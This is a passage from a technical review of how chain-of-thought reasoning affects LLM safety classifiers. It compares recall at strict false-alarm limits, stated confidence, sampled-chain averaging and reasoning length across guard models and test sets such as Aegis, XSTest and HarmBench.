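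Real scores are rarely tied this neatly, but QwQ-32B shows a similar jump on the XSTest replies, 78 of which are harmful. With reasoning, it caught 20 of the harmful replies when false alarms were limited to 1%, and 72 when the limit was 3%. These limits allowed three and eleven false alarms, so a handful of harmless replies with very high scores accounted for nearly all of the loss at 1%. In direct mode, it caught 71 at 1% and 75 at 3%.

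### Recall at 1%, 3% and 5%

The table gives Chegini and colleagues' average recall across their nine safety test sets, with larger sets given more weight.

| Model | Direct, 1% | Reasoning, 1% | Direct, 3% | Reasoning, 3% | Direct, 5% | Reasoning, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 40.0% | 13.8% | 54.8% | 32.2% | 62.6% | 46.0% |
| K2-Think | 39.8% | 16.1% | 55.4% | 37.7% | 62.9% | 49.6% |
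| QwQ-32B | 31.7% | 8.1% | 52.2% | 27.3% | 59.1% | 40.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 39.9% | 22.3% | 55.5% | 43.4% | 63.4% | 54.9% |
| Llama-3-1B | 21.7% | 3.5% | 34.3% | 10.6% | 41.8% | 20.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 36.1% | 24.1% | 54.4% | 44.9% | 62.5% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.5% | 21.7% | 48.7% | 41.5% | 58.0% | 52.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 31.8% | 29.5% | 49.3% | 44.2% | 57.4% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.6% | 30.4% | 53.5% | 50.3% | 62.3% | 59.7% |

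The fine-tuned Llama had the largest gap. At the default threshold, it caught 76.9% of harmful items with reasoning but also flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. With false alarms cut to 1%, it caught 13.8% of harmful items with reasoning, about a third of what it caught in direct mode. Direct mode did better even though the model had trained only on examples with reasoning and its direct verdicts at the default threshold were poor.

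For most models, the recall gap between direct mode and reasoning shrinks as the limit on false alarms loosens. The fine-tuned Llama's gap falls from 26 points at a 1% limit to 17 at 5%. QwQ-32B's gap stays at about 24 or 25 points from 1% to 3% before falling to 19. Its recall with reasoning still rises from a quarter of its direct-mode recall to about two-thirds. At a 15% limit, which few services could accept, the two modes are within 1.3 points of each other for the four larger general-purpose models.

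The averages are more reliable than the results for single test sets. Aegis has only about 127 harmless items, so a 1% limit allows one false alarm, and a single harmless prompt with a high score can determine the result. Chegini and colleagues state that direct mode does better at 1% on every model and dataset, but K2-Think scored 40.9% on Aegis with reasoning and 28.4% without it.

The researchers also chose a separate threshold for each test set, using that set's own labels. Operators of a live service have to choose a threshold in advance and apply it to mixed traffic, so they may not match the reported recall, whether or not the model reasons.

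Wrong labels matter more when false alarms must be rare than they do for F1. If 15 of 1,000 items labeled harmless are actually harmful, a perfect classifier would score them as high as the other harmful text, and the test would count them as false alarms. This could lower reasoning's measured performance more than direct mode's if reasoning gives these items near-certain scores while direct mode gives them middling ones. Some of the gap may therefore come from the labels, and rechecking the highest-scoring items labeled harmless in each mode would show how much.

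The choice of label words doesn't explain the gap. In the conference version of the study, Chegini and colleagues changed the labels for Qwen2.5-32B to all capitals and then to all lower case. Direct mode still had higher recall than reasoning on all three test sets. On ToxicChat, direct mode's recall was 49.7% with capitals and 54.1% with lower case, compared with 36.7% and 40.6% for reasoning. But the labels did affect the size of the gap. On BeaverTails, recall with reasoning rose from 8.9% with the original labels to between 18% and 20% with the new ones, while direct mode stayed at 29% or 30%.

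Na found a similar gap between two different models. LeanGuard, the small encoder trained only on labels, caught 44.8% of harmful items at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 10.1% for the reasoning guard. The average F1 scores of LeanGuard and the 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner differ by less than a point, so F1 does not show this gap. But the models also differ in architecture and original training. Comparing Na's label-only Llama with its reasoning counterpart would isolate the effect of reasoning. Na attributes the gap to extreme scores but relies on Chegini and colleagues for that explanation.

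### Why do the scores become so extreme?

With reasoning, most of the fine-tuned Llama's scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including those for its wrong verdicts. In direct mode, more scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and the model's mistakes tended to be among them. This helps when false alarms must be rare, because raising the threshold removes uncertain false alarms first. The token-by-token readings described earlier show the probability of "unsafe" climbing towards 1 as the model writes the reasoning that leads to a false alarm.

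Written reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because the loss varies too much between models. With false alarms limited to 1%, reasoning lowered recall by only 2.3 points in Llama-3-8B without safety training and 2.2 points in Qwen2.5-14B, but by 18 to 24 points in the three models built to reason. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on GuardReasoner's data also cut its recall with reasoning from 29.5% to 13.8%, but raised its recall without reasoning from 31.8% to 40.0%.

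Training on explanations could produce this pattern. Every explanation in GuardReasoner's data supports the correct label, so a model can reduce its training loss by giving nearly all the probability to whichever label the explanation supports. The data contains no persuasive explanations followed by the opposite label, so training doesn't push the model to remain uncertain after confident but mistaken reasoning. This is an inference from how developers make the data, and it doesn't explain the 18-point loss in Llama-3-1B, which had no such training but was also the weakest model in the study.

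Reasoning did especially badly with the fine-tuned model on the XSTest replies. At the default threshold, it caught 76 of the 78 harmful replies, with 66 false alarms. At a 5% limit, which allows 18 false alarms, it caught only two, while direct mode caught 70. Ranking the flagged replies at random would have caught about 20. So either many scores were tied, as in the invented test, or the model scored some false alarms higher than nearly all the harmful replies.

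Chegini and colleagues tested whether arguing both sides would restore some of the doubt that one-sided chains may remove. They asked Llama-3-8B to give reasons each Aegis text might be safe and reasons it might be unsafe before its verdict. Recall at a 1% false-alarm limit rose from 15.9% to about 21% in either order, still far below the 44.0% of direct mode. They conclude that one-sided reasoning does not fully explain the problem, but the limit allows only one false alarm on this test set, so the experiment is too small to settle that. Telling the model to flag text only when highly certain also narrowed the gap without closing it.

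### Confidence stated in words

A service without access to label probabilities could prompt the model for a confidence score instead. Chegini and colleagues asked QwQ-32B for a verdict and a confidence score from 0 to 100, and compared these scores with the label probabilities under the same prompt.

| Score used | Recall at 1%, direct | Recall at 1%, reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the label | 30.6% | 16.8% |
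| Confidence stated by the model | 10.0% | 15.5% |

The first row differs from QwQ-32B's results in the earlier table because the model also had to state its confidence here. This change to the prompt roughly doubled recall with reasoning, from 8.1% to 16.8%, and barely affected direct mode. Recall with reasoning at strict limits evidently depends on the prompt, though it was well below direct mode's with both prompts.

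Stated confidence fails when false alarms must be rare because the model gives many items the same number. If it gives its highest confidence to 15 of 1,000 harmless items, even the strictest threshold flags all 15, so a service with a 1% false-alarm limit can't flag anything and recall is zero. This seems to be why recall was exactly zero on five of the nine test sets in direct mode and four with reasoning. Across all items, stated confidence ranks texts in much the same order as the label probabilities, with an average rank correlation above 0.8. But recall at a strict limit depends on the order of the few highest-scoring items, which are the ones that are tied.

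Reasoning did improve the results from the model's stated confidence, from 10.0% to 15.5%. This nearly closed the gap between stated confidence and the label's probability. On OpenAI Moderation, stated confidence did much better, at 29.0% against 6.7% for the label's probability. This suggests that once the model has reasoned, the label's probability holds little more usable information than a round number would.

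Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compared stated confidence, on a scale of 1 to 10, with label probability in six general-purpose models on seven safety test sets, without reasoning. For every model, the stated confidence was better calibrated, meaning it was closer to the share of verdicts that were right, but the label probability was better at ranking verdicts from most to least likely to be right. Recall under a strict false-alarm limit depends on ranking, so good calibration doesn't guarantee good recall. Hu also corrected the models' overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides each model's log-odds by a constant. This cut the calibration error by a factor of about three to six but left the order of the items unchanged, so it can't improve recall at a 1% limit.

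### Where reasoning catches more

On the study's other task, checking whether a document supports an answer, reasoning also lowered average recall at a 1% false-alarm rate for every model. The clearest exception was CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19, where QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6% without.

Chegini and colleagues attribute this to the small number of false alarms. QwQ-32B wrongly flagged only 2.4% of CovidQA's supported answers when it reasoned, so the threshold had few mistakes to remove. Similarly, reasoning would have reached 90% recall in the invented test if it had scored only eight harmless items at 0.999 instead of 15. The results on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, fit this explanation. Reasoning wrongly flagged 27.6% of the supported answers there, and its recall at a 1% false-alarm limit was 23.6%, compared with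 54.0% in direct mode.

Reasoning also helped several models besides QwQ-32B on CovidQA. DeepSeek-R1 caught 79.4% with reasoning and 36.2% without it, and K2-Think caught 79.6% with reasoning and 44.0% without it. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B also improved, but the general-purpose models with 8 billion parameters or fewer did not. Llama-3-8B caught 1.0% with reasoning and 12.0% without it. Two models fine-tuned to check answers by reasoning also did better without it.

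Reasoning can raise recall at a strict false-alarm limit if it makes the model accurate enough to eliminate nearly all its false alarms. On the safety sets, QwQ-32B came closest to this on the XSTest replies, where with reasoning it wrongly flagged 5.2% of harmless replies, still too many for a 1% limit.

### Would several chains give a finer score?

One objection is that these experiments give reasoning mode an unnecessarily crude score. A model could write many different chains about the same text, and the score from one chain depends on which one it happened to write. The probability that reasoning ends in a given label is an average over all of them:

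P(y | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) · P(y | x, r)

Here x is the text, r is a chain and y is the label. The sum gives more weight to chains the model is more likely to write. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) gives the same formula as an average over sampled chains. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) distinguishes this average from the probability the model gives when it answers without thinking. Therefore, neither that direct score nor the score from a single chain can replace the average.

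In practice, a service would sample K chains and average their scores. Suppose a harmless prompt scores 0.999 after six chains out of ten and 0.001 after the other four, for an average of 0.6. A plainly harmful prompt that scores 0.999 every time averages 0.999, so a threshold can now separate the two. If averaging lowered the scores of all 15 false alarms in the invented test this way, recall at a 1% false-alarm limit would rise from 5% to 90%. Even without averaging, flagging a random two-thirds of the items at 0.999 would give ten false alarms on average and catch about 62 harmful items, slightly more than direct mode.

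Averaging works only if the chains disagree about the false alarms. Na found that resampling the chain rarely changed the verdict, and in Na's later study, two chains for the same text disagreed only 2.5% of the time. Even that much disagreement could be enough, because it could come from about 5% of items on which the chains split evenly. In the invented test, that would be 55 of the 1,100 items, and averaging would work very well if they included the 15 false alarms. The benefit depends on how often chains disagree about high-scoring harmless items, which neither of Na's studies measured.

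Small samples would also leave many ties. If 95% of a model's chains flag a harmless prompt, ten chains will all flag it about 60% of the time, and its average will match that of a harmful prompt that all ten flag. Separating such cases requires many more chains, each of which uses as much compute as a full reasoning verdict.

Research is mixed on whether reasoning improves calibration. Chegini and colleagues cite Yoon and colleagues (2025), who found that it does on average, and Mei and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning models often stay overconfident and sometimes become more so with deeper reasoning. A third study they cite, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), supports the objection because it found that models don't reliably reveal their uncertainty through reasoning alone and that sampling is necessary.

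The closest direct test comes from search. In *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on the same data, with and without reasoning, to score how relevant a passage is to a query. Search engines sort passages by these scores, so the order of the scores matters, as it does under a strict false-positive limit.

On one test set, the 7-billion-parameter model trained without reasoning gave 11.4% of passages a score between 0.1 and 0.9, while the reasoning version scored almost none in that range. When the researchers made the reasoning version skip its reasoning, 21.4% of its scores fell in that range. On most test sets, skipping made it worse at yes-or-no relevance judgements but better at ranking passages. This is much like the trade-off between accuracy and the share of harm caught when false alarms must be rare.

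Jedidi and colleagues then combined several sampled reasoning chains for each passage. This improved the reasoning model, but the model trained without reasoning still ranked passages better. For yes-or-no judgements, combining chains raised the reasoning model's F1 by 0.5 to 1.8 points on four of five test sets, but it remained below the other model's F1 on all five. If the same holds for safety, combining chains would recover some of the lost recall but not all of it. The result may not carry over, though, because partial relevance is common in search and may have no close equivalent in a test set that labels every text as harmful or harmless.

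Models that grade other models' replies also lose intermediate scores when they reason. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had models score replies from 1 to 9 and measured how widely each model spread its probability over the scores. Chain-of-thought cut GPT-4o's average spread from about 10% of the scale to 4% on one benchmark. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that a model loses its initial uncertainty when it commits to one chain, which is the premise of the objection.

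In that benchmark's safety section, the judge has to score the better of two replies higher. Using the average of the score distribution, Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly 80.8% of the time without chain-of-thought and 73.0% with it, while GPT-4o did about equally well either way. Wang, Zhang and Choi say they did not test combining many chains.

Hu tested repeated sampling on safety data, but with direct verdicts. Each model answered five times, and Hu measured confidence by how much the answers agreed. To test how well this measure identified errors, Hu removed each model's least confident verdicts step by step and averaged the error rate of those that remained. Agreement did worse than label probabilities for all six models. For Gemma-2-9B, the average error rate was 16.3% with agreement and 8.2% with label probabilities. Five yes-or-no answers allow only three levels of agreement, so this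 score is also coarse. A service that samples chains should average the label probabilities instead of counting votes, although this gains little if every probability is close to 0 or 1.

None of these studies averages scores over several reasoning chains on safety data and measures recall at a strict limit, so the objection remains untested in that setting. A straightforward test would run the fine-tuned Llama with one, five and twenty chains per item and measure how far its 13.8% recall rises. To be fair, the test should also give direct mode the same computation, for example by averaging its scores over several wordings of the prompt.

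## Does longer reasoning make the verdict worse?

On standard test sets, a guard model trained to write one sentence of reasoning does about as well as one trained to write fifteen. Much longer reasoning may lower accuracy, but the largest reported drop could come partly from answers that the model never finished. Talk of "overthinking" mixes three claims, and the evidence for them differs:

- Thinking can be worse than not thinking. *GMP* supports this on one of its two tasks and gives mixed results on the other.
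- Long reasoning can be worse than short reasoning. The scores of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b at high effort support this. Le, Goh and Tang (2026), in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*, also found that extra thinking lowered scores, though the thinking in their tests was brief.
- Long reasoning can be no better than short reasoning, so the extra text wastes time. The experiments with sentence limits in *Safety Through Reasoning* support this for standard test sets, but not for unfamiliar policies.

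### One guard at three effort settings

Kazemi Rad and colleagues ran gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on the same texts at low, medium and high reasoning effort. This tests the effect of length better than Na's comparison of long and short chains, where the guard may have written longer chains for harder texts.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 85.1% | 83.7% | 73.9% |
| HarmBench | 100% | 100% | 96.0% |
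| WildGuardTest | 87.4% | 86.0% | 77.4% |
| SORRY-Bench | 94.1% | 93.8% | 83.9% |
| XSTest | 89.4% | 89.6% | 83.0% |
| Average F1 on these five | 91.2% | 90.6% | 82.8% |
| F1 on AdaGuard's held-out policies | 86.7% | 86.6% | 77.7% |
| Output tokens per item | 199 | 570 | 1,600 |
| Seconds per item | 8.1 | 22.1 | 63.0 |

Going from low to medium effort nearly tripled the output but barely changed the scores. The average fell by 0.6 points, which could easily be noise. At high effort, scores on all six sets were 4 to 10 points lower than at medium. The model's average on the five fixed sets was the highest in the study at low effort, but at high effort it fell below the 84.0% that DynaGuard-8B, a smaller guard, scored without reasoning.

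The gpt-oss-safeguard models have no setting that turns reasoning off, so these scores can't show whether reasoning is worse than no reasoning. DynaGuard-8B, which can run either way, averaged 84.8% with reasoning, 0.8 points more than without, and its output grew only from 58 to 151 tokens.

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench contain only harmful requests, so precision is always 100% and recall can be calculated from F1 as R = F1 / (2 − F1). Assuming the scores are F1 for harmful items, recall fell between medium and high effort from 100% to 92% on HarmBench and from 88% to 72% on SORRY-Bench. This suggests that at high effort the model either passed more harmful requests or failed to give a verdict on more of them.

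### Did the model finish its answers?

If a model reaches its token limit while still reasoning, it gives no verdict, and a scoring program may count the missing verdict as "harmless". Kazemi Rad and colleagues don't report a token limit for gpt-oss-safeguard in these tests, or how many of its answers lacked a readable verdict, so their results don't show how much of the drop came from unfinished answers.

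Missing verdicts could explain the whole drop if they affected about 8% of answers on HarmBench and 18% on SORRY-Bench. While training AdaGuard, the researchers capped some samples at 4,096 tokens. If the same cap applied here, 18% of answers could have reached it with the overall average still at 1,600 tokens, as long as the other answers averaged about 1,050.

gpt-oss-20b, from which OpenAI made the safeguard model, failed this way much more often. It gave no usable answer for 92% of the texts in one *GMP* task, and for about 94% in the other under three of the four sets of rules. Most of these answers were empty. *GMP* treats them as refusals and leaves the model out of its main results, but a model that runs out of tokens while thinking can also return an empty answer. Such failures must depend on the set-up, because the same model scored 99.0% on HarmBench in AdaGuard's tests at its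 default effort.

gpt-oss-safeguard-20b did better with more reasoning effort on a test of knowledge, a version of the MMLU exam translated into 14 languages. Its accuracy rose from 72.2% at low effort to 75.6% at medium and 76.8% at high, according to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025). The report doesn't break down the model's moderation scores by effort, so it doesn't show whether moderation improves too.

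Long reasoning could also have caused real mistakes. OpenAI warns that the model's chain-of-thought can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy it should apply. A longer chain has more chances to include such content. This would match findings from other fields, where accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. Since unfinished answers may account for some of the eight-point drop, it is best treated as an upper estimate of the harm from long reasoning in this model.

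### Thinking on and off in GMP

*GMP* has two tasks. In the first, the model lists which of 12 rules a text breaks, such as those on insults, drug abuse or attacks on a religion. This task has 420 harmless texts and 980 harmful ones, and about four-fifths of the harmful ones break more than one rule. In the second, the model gives a yes-or-no verdict on 2,000 texts under the rules of four invented settings. One setting, an esports chat, bans insults about gender but allows other insults.

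The researchers ran two models on both tasks with thinking switched on and off.

| | DeepSeek-v3.1, off | DeepSeek-v3.1, on | GLM-4.5, off | GLM-4.5, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing rules: macro F1 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Listing rules: micro F1 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Listing rules: coverage | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Listing rules: safety accuracy | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
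| Changing rules: average F1 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Tokens per item | 592 | 1,936 | 629 | 1,251 |
| Seconds per item | 9.7 | 70.0 | 4.6 | 11.2 |

Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for each rule, so a rule with 34 examples counts as much as one with 575. Micro F1 pools all the labels. DeepSeek's micro F1 fell even more than its macro F1, so its losses weren't confined to rare kinds of harm.

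Coverage is the average share of a harmful text's labels that the model finds. A model can have low coverage and still flag every harmful text. For example, if it reports the racism in a post but overlooks the insult, it has still flagged the post.

Safety accuracy is more relevant to a yes-or-no classifier. *GMP* defines it as the share of harmless texts that the model passes. But the four-decimal scores, such as 0.9543 and 0.9629, correspond to whole numbers of texts out of all 1,400, not out of the 420 harmless ones, so they may be the share of all texts that the model judged correctly. Under either definition, the error rate roughly doubled with thinking, from 3% to 6% for DeepSeek and from 4% to 8% for GLM.

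The researchers suggest that thinking adds unnecessary abstraction and leads models away from the literal rules. The results on the other task, where the rules change between settings, don't fit this explanation well. Straying from the rules should hurt accuracy at least as much there, because the right verdict depends on exactly what each setting bans. Yet DeepSeek improved by five points with thinking, while GLM dropped by two.

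Thinking might have lowered scores by making models apply a definition too literally. The prompt defines an insult as an attack "without targeting protected traits", but the labels often combine "insult" with a protected trait. The paper's opening example, a short post with racist and sexist abuse, has labels for racism, sexism and insult. Reasoning carefully from the definition might lead a model to leave out "insult", the most common label in the test. The researchers don't publish scores for each rule with thinking on and off, so this is only a possible explanation.

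DeepSeek-v3.1 also helped label the test texts, along with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. When at least two of them agreed on a text, their answer became the label, and when all three disagreed, a human expert decided. The paper doesn't say whether DeepSeek labelled the texts in thinking mode. If it didn't, its direct answers would tend to match its own earlier votes, and thinking would look worse than it is.

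DeepSeek's vote on the labels can't explain all of the loss, because GLM-4.5 had no part in the labelling and still lost six points of macro F1. GLM's loss is therefore the safer estimate. Without thinking, the two models scored about the same, so voting on the labels gave DeepSeek no obvious advantage. The labels might still favour direct answers from any model, because GPT-4o, which also voted, has no thinking mode. But the same three models labelled the changing-rules task, where thinking helped DeepSeek.

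The token counts probably include the prompt, because a direct answer was just a short list of labels, a reason of up to 20 words and a confidence score. If so, thinking added about 1,340 tokens for DeepSeek and 620 for GLM. DeepSeek wrote more and its performance fell more when listing rules, but it improved on the changing rules, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of length.

### Extra thinking before a structured answer

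The reasoning in the prompt-attack study was much shorter. Le and colleagues at Singapore's government technology agency tested whether general-purpose models could detect attempts to make a chatbot break its rules. Their test has 770 ordinary prompts from public-service chatbots and 159 automatically generated attacks.

The unusually explicit instructions require the model to ignore any fictional or academic framing and look at the underlying request. Asking how phishing works counts as an attack, but asking how to identify phishing emails does not, because its wording is defensive.

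These are the scores without thinking:

| Model | F1 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 87.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 85.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81.4% |

Le and colleagues then turned thinking on, with a budget of 1,024 tokens for Gemini and Claude models and low reasoning effort for GPT models. Every model they compared had a lower F1 with thinking than without it. Le and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning adds needless complexity when the instructions are already explicit.

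Small differences in these scores mean little because the test has only 159 attacks. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite caught 138 of them and raised 30 false alarms. If it had missed three more attacks, its F1 would have fallen by about a point. The researchers also note that the models sometimes change their verdicts between identical runs. All the models' scores moved in the same direction, which is stronger evidence, though the models judged the same prompts and may have misclassified the same ones.

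The version without thinking also had to reason before its verdict, by choosing a category, rating the potential harm and critiquing its own draft judgement. The study therefore compared some reasoning with more reasoning, and does not support the claim that reasoning is worse than none.

Another of its experiments suggests that some reasoning helped. For every model tested, the structured prompt beat a prompt from OpenAI's Guardrails library that asks for a verdict and a confidence score without the intermediate steps. The two prompts also contain different rules, so the reasoning may account for only part of that gain.

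### One sentence or fifteen

*Safety Through Reasoning*, a paper from Nvidia, controlled the length of reasoning through training. The original explanations in its training data averaged 15 sentences, or about 300 tokens. It used DeepSeek-R1 to rewrite them to fit limits of between one and ten sentences, with the one-sentence versions averaging about 15 tokens. It then fine-tuned models on the shortened explanations.

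| Average F1 | Labels only | One sentence | Full length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, nine safety sets | 83.2% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Llama, DynaGuardrail | 87.1% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| Llama, CoSA | 81.8% | 83.7% | 88.2% |
| Gemma, nine safety sets | 80.7% | 83.2% | 83.0% |
| Gemma, DynaGuardrail | 84.4% | 86.6% | 83.0% |
| Gemma, CoSA | 81.8% | 81.9% | 83.7% |

On the nine safety sets, the other 14 sentences of reasoning did not raise the average, but they made verdicts slower. A verdict took 0.019 seconds without reasoning, 35% longer with one sentence of reasoning, and 171% longer with full-length reasoning.

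The averages are equal, but the results differ by dataset. Llama scored higher with full-length reasoning than with one sentence of reasoning on OpenAI Moderation (79.3% against 76.9%) and on the XSTest replies (93.8% against 92.3%). It scored lower on the replies in Aegis 2.0 (77.0% against 80.5%) and JailbreakBench, a set of attacks on chatbots (85.0% against 87.4%). The extra reasoning may therefore be harmful for some kinds of text, not just wasteful, though each gap comes from a single pair of trained models.

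It's also unclear whether writing the one sentence improves the verdict. A sentence such as "The user wants help stealing a car" leaves little to work out afterwards. The dual-mode Llama did slightly better still, without writing any reasoning, so the gain over the label-only model may come mostly from training on explanations.

Longer reasoning was more useful on CoSA's unusual policies. In each of the study's four pairs of models, one model reasons at full length and the other in one sentence. The pairs are the two in the table, a Llama pair trained on Aegis 2.0, and a Llama pair also trained on dialogues about staying on topic. In all four, the full-length model scored higher on CoSA, by 1.8 to 4.5 points. On DynaGuardrail, whose policies are more familiar, it never scored higher and sometimes scored lower.

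These experiments stop at about 300 tokens, far below the 1,600 that gpt-oss-safeguard-20b generated at high effort, so they don't contradict that model's drop in accuracy. But longer outputs don't always reduce accuracy. AdaGuard's own model averaged 90.0% on the five fixed sets with 1,069 tokens and 89.8% with 116. However, AdaGuard divides its reasoning among several policies, so it may generate only a few sentences about each one.

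## Which kinds of content show these failures?

Reasoning tends to lower scores slightly on plainly harmful requests and raise them on harmless prompts with alarming words. It helps most on cases that are hard for models to classify. But much of this pattern would also appear if reasoning just made models flag less text, so test-set scores alone aren't enough to establish that reasoning works better on some kinds of content than others.

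### Results by test set

Two studies report results for each test set in both direct and reasoning modes. Kazemi Rad and colleagues report F1 for AdaGuard and DynaGuard-8B, which judged only prompts. Chegini and colleagues report accuracy on prompts and replies. The last column below shows the average change from direct to reasoning mode across seven of their models without safety training. It excludes the much weaker Llama-3-1B, which gained 40 points on the XSTest replies alone.

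| Content | Test set | Share harmful | AdaGuard F1, direct → reasoning | DynaGuard F1, direct → reasoning | Seven models, change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit harmful requests | HarmBench requests | 100% | 100.0 → 99.0 | 87.1 → 87.0 | – |
| Explicit harmful requests | SORRY-Bench | 100% | 92.9 → 89.6 | 86.5 → 86.2 | – |
| Mixed prompts | Aegis | 64% | 84.4 → 83.4 | 78.9 → 80.5 | −2.3 |
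| Mixed prompts | WildGuardTest prompts | 44% | 84.6 → 86.3 | 79.3 → 80.8 | −0.7 |
| Mixed prompts | OpenAI Moderation | 31% | – | – | +5.9 |
| Mixed prompts | ToxicChat | 13% | – | – | +0.5 |
| Harmless prompts with alarming words, plus harmful contrasts | XSTest prompts | – | 87.3 → 91.7 | 88.2 → 89.6 | – |
| Harmful and harmless replies | BeaverTails | 57% | – | – | −1.7 |
| Harmful and harmless replies | SafeRLHF | 50% | – | – | +0.1 |
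| Harmful and harmless replies | HarmBench replies | 45% | – | – | +0.4 |
| Harmful and harmless replies | XSTest replies | 17% | – | – | +1.3 |
| Text judged by a supplied policy | AdaGuard's unseen policies | – | 86.6 → 88.2 | 79.6 → 79.4 | – |

Most of the shares of harmful content are estimates based on error rates published by Chegini and colleagues. The Aegis share is for the original dataset, but AdaGuard and DynaGuard used Aegis 2.0. The table omits the WildGuardTest replies because their labels may describe the prompts rather than the replies.

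AdaGuard lost F1 on both sets of explicit requests and gained most on XSTest. DynaGuard's F1 changed in the same direction as AdaGuard's on those three sets and on WildGuardTest, but it fell by only 0.1 and 0.3 points on the explicit requests. The two guards' changes differed in direction on Aegis 2.0 and on unseen policies.

AdaGuard lost only one point on HarmBench when it used reasoning. It caught every request in direct mode, so reasoning could not improve on that, and it still caught 98% with reasoning. If the test used the usual 239 requests, it missed about five.

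The loss on SORRY-Bench is harder to dismiss. It corresponds to a fall in recall from about 87% to 81%. But AdaGuard's automatic mode, which reasons about only some of the policies it receives, scored 95.8% there, well above both other modes. The model may have chosen well when to reason, or scores on this set may vary by several points because of factors other than reasoning, such as the output format each mode requires.

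### Do the models just flag less?

The seven general-purpose and reasoning models seem to show a sharp contrast between two sets of mixed text.

| Accuracy | Aegis, direct | Aegis, reasoning | OpenAI Moderation, direct | OpenAI Moderation, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 82.7% | 73.5% | 75.8% | 86.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.1% | 80.5% | 75.1% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 85.5% | 82.5% | 70.2% | 83.7% |
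| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.1% | 81.3% | 75.2% | 85.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2% | 86.6% | 75.1% | 77.1% |
| K2-Think | 84.4% | 83.3% | 81.2% | 87.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 81.1% | 85.0% | 81.3% | 78.1% |

Reasoning lowered accuracy on Aegis and raised it on OpenAI Moderation for Llama and all three Qwen2.5 models. The three models built to reason didn't follow this pattern consistently, and DeepSeek-R1 reversed it.

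Some of the Aegis changes are small enough to be chance, because the set has only 359 prompts. If the two modes disagreed on a tenth of them, chance alone could move accuracy by about 3.3 points in either direction. The loss for Qwen2.5-14B is within that range, and the loss for Qwen2.5-7B is slightly outside it. OpenAI Moderation has 1,680 texts, so its gains of more than 10 points are far too large to be chance of this kind.

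The contrast between Aegis and OpenAI Moderation may come mostly from their different shares of harmful items, rather than from what the texts are about. If reasoning lowered the share of items a model flags by 10 percentage points among both harmful and harmless items, accuracy would fall by 2.8 points on Aegis, where 64% of items are harmful, and rise by 3.8 points on OpenAI Moderation, where 31% are. The average changes in the first table are roughly similar, at −2.3 and +5.9.

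The other sets roughly fit this pattern too. BeaverTails is the only other set where most items are harmful, and it has the second-largest average loss. ToxicChat and the XSTest replies are mostly harmless but don't show the large gains expected of such sets. Direct mode was already right on more than 90% of those items on average, which left few false alarms to remove.

AUC helps separate the two explanations because it doesn't depend on the threshold. On OpenAI Moderation, reasoning lowered the AUC of all three Qwen2.5 models by 0.010 to 0.017, even though their accuracy rose. The AUC of the three models built to reason fell by 0.021 to 0.041 on OpenAI Moderation and rose by 0.007 to 0.010 on Aegis. K2-Think's accuracy moved in the opposite direction to its AUC on both sets.

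So the large accuracy gains on OpenAI Moderation don't mean that reasoning made these models better at telling harmful text from harmless text there. A higher threshold in direct mode might have achieved the same gains without the extra computation. The AUC figures are also imperfect, because reasoning pushes scores to the extremes and creates near-ties, which can lower AUC even if the verdicts are good.

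AdaGuard's results are open to the same explanation. If a guard flags less, its score can only fall on all-harmful sets such as HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, while on XSTest it also avoids false alarms. Telling a general shift toward flagging less from a real difference between kinds of content would require the misses and false alarms for each set, but Kazemi Rad and colleagues report only F1.

Reasoning can also make a model flag more content. When it reasoned, Chegini and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama-3-8B raised many more false alarms on the HarmBench and XSTest replies, yet its accuracy rose on all four sets of prompts, by 0.3 to 14.9 points. Its accuracy also rose by 2.3 points on the BeaverTails replies, so reasoning did not make it worse at classifying replies in general.

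The XSTest results for prompts and replies should therefore be considered separately. Both guards in the first table classified alarming prompts better with reasoning. On replies to such prompts, reasoning improved the results of four of the seven untrained models, worsened those of the other three, and greatly worsened those of the fine-tuned model.

### Easy and hard judgements

Difficulty is a better guide to where these failures occur than the name of a test set. Kazemi Rad and colleagues had three models judge each pairing of a text and a policy in their unseen-policy test, then labeled the pairing easy or hard based on how often the verdicts agreed. About 31% of the pairings were hard.

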